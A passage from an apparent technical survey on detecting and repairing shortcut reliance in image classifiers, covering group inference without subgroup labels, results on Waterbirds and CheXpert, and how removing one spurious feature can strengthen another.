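A classifier trained on $x'$ has less information about the bird, so it relies more on the background. It tends to misclassify waterbirds pictured on land, and the method treats the misclassified images in each class as a minority group.

**Probe.** A second classifier, trained on the original vectors, predicts both the class and the inferred group. Its loss for an image in group $g$ is

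$$-\log\frac{p_g^{\kappa}\,e^{h_g}}{\sum_{g'}p_{g'}^{\kappa}\,e^{h_{g'}}}$$

where $h_g$ is the classifier's score for the group, $p_g$ is the group's share of the training data, and $\kappa$ is close to 1. Waterbirds on water outnumber those on land by 1,057 to 56. If the inferred groups were exact and $\kappa=1$, the formula would give the larger group a head start of 19 to 1. The classifier doesn't need to learn that difference in frequency, and the method drops the head start after training.

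**Aggregate.** The last step adds the weights of the groups in each class to make an ordinary two-class classifier.

On Waterbirds, this raised worst-group accuracy from 7.9% to 84.3% for CLIP with ResNet-50, compared with 86.8% when true subgroup labels were used. Average accuracy fell from 93.5% to 88.3%. For ViT-L/14, the same approach raised worst-group accuracy from 65.9% to 87.2%. The 76-point gain for ResNet-50 is not comparable with the 23-point gain that Yang and colleagues report, because worst-group accuracy under ordinary training was 54.4% in their setup and 7.9% in this one.

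The inferred minority groups contained 80.4% of the worst group's images, but only 44.3% of the images in the inferred groups came from the worst group. Some of the others may have belonged to the second rare group, so 44.3% probably understates how accurate the inferred labels were. For every dataset except one, Zhu and colleagues chose the final model by its worst-group accuracy on validation data, which they could only measure with subgroup labels for the validation images.

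To use the method on free text, a team would have to get class labels by searching the captions. If an image got the wrong label, the biased classifier could appear to have misclassified it, and the method would then give the image extra weight as if it belonged to a rare group.

CHORD, a later method from *Let Samples Sing in Chorus* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), removes some of these requirements. It uses no subgroup labels, even for choosing the final model, but still needs class labels. It uses several other models to find candidate ways of dividing each class, and keeps the evidence that holds up in the model being repaired. On CheXpert chest X-rays, it raised worst-group accuracy from 31.2% to 71.4% but lowered average accuracy from 89.8% to 81.6%.

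*Debiased Prompt Tuning in Vision-Language Model without Annotations* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses the model's own zero-shot recognition to identify incidental features. This avoids labelling images by hand, but it requires the feature to be described in words.

### When the repair targets the wrong feature

Removing one shortcut can make another more harmful. Suppose a model adds 1 to its score for "butterfly" when it sees the insect. It also adds 1.2 for flowers and 0.5 for a photographer's watermark, and subtracts the same amounts when they are absent. It answers "butterfly" if the total is above zero:

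| Butterfly photograph | Before repair | After removing reliance on the watermark |
|---|---|---|
| No flowers, watermark | 1 − 1.2 + 0.5 = 0.3 | 1 − 1.2 = −0.2 |
| No flowers, no watermark | 1 − 1.2 − 0.5 = −0.7 | 1 − 1.2 = −0.2 |

The repair worked as intended, but the model now misses butterflies without flowers even when the image has a watermark, because the watermark had been compensating for the missing flowers.

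Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, proves that this can happen in a linear model and found the same pattern in classifiers trained on labelled pictures of birds. The background and a watermark both correlated with the type of bird. Alavi edited the training images to break one correlation at a time, then both:

| Correlation removed | Only the background misleading | Only the watermark misleading | Worst group |
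|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.9% | 97.3% | 66.5% |
| Background | – | 93.5% | 93.4% |
| Watermark | 86.2% | – | 85.8% |
| Both | – | – | 98.2% |

Each partial fix improved results on the worst-performing group but made the model rely more on the remaining shortcut. On UrbanCars, a method that gives extra weight to misclassified images closed the gap caused by the background but widened the gap caused by the second object to 16.4 points.

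The repaired model has to be audited again, and with more than the original test. RaVL's repair trains the model to match flower regions less closely to the class names, and its discovery stage uses that same match to decide which regions caused the errors. A second search could therefore miss the flower cluster even if the model's vector for the whole image still depended on flowers. Hiding or replacing the flowers in new photographs would be a more independent check.

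Worst-group accuracy can also rise without any change to the model's internal features. *Re-evaluating Group Robustness via Adaptive Class-Specific Scaling* (2024) describes a method that only rescales a trained model's class scores. In one test, this raised worst-group accuracy from 76.3% to 89.3%.

According to the survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), the usual evaluations mainly confirm that a model avoids a known shortcut and don't show whether it now uses relevant features. A new search for shortcuts after a repair should therefore include features that the repair did not target.

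The search should measure changes in the model's scores as well as its answers. Alavi trained classifiers on pictures of cats and dogs with eight planted shortcuts. Changing one shortcut rarely changed an answer because the other seven still supported the same answer, so a test that counted changed answers found no shortcuts in three of five runs. A test that measured changes in the score found all eight.
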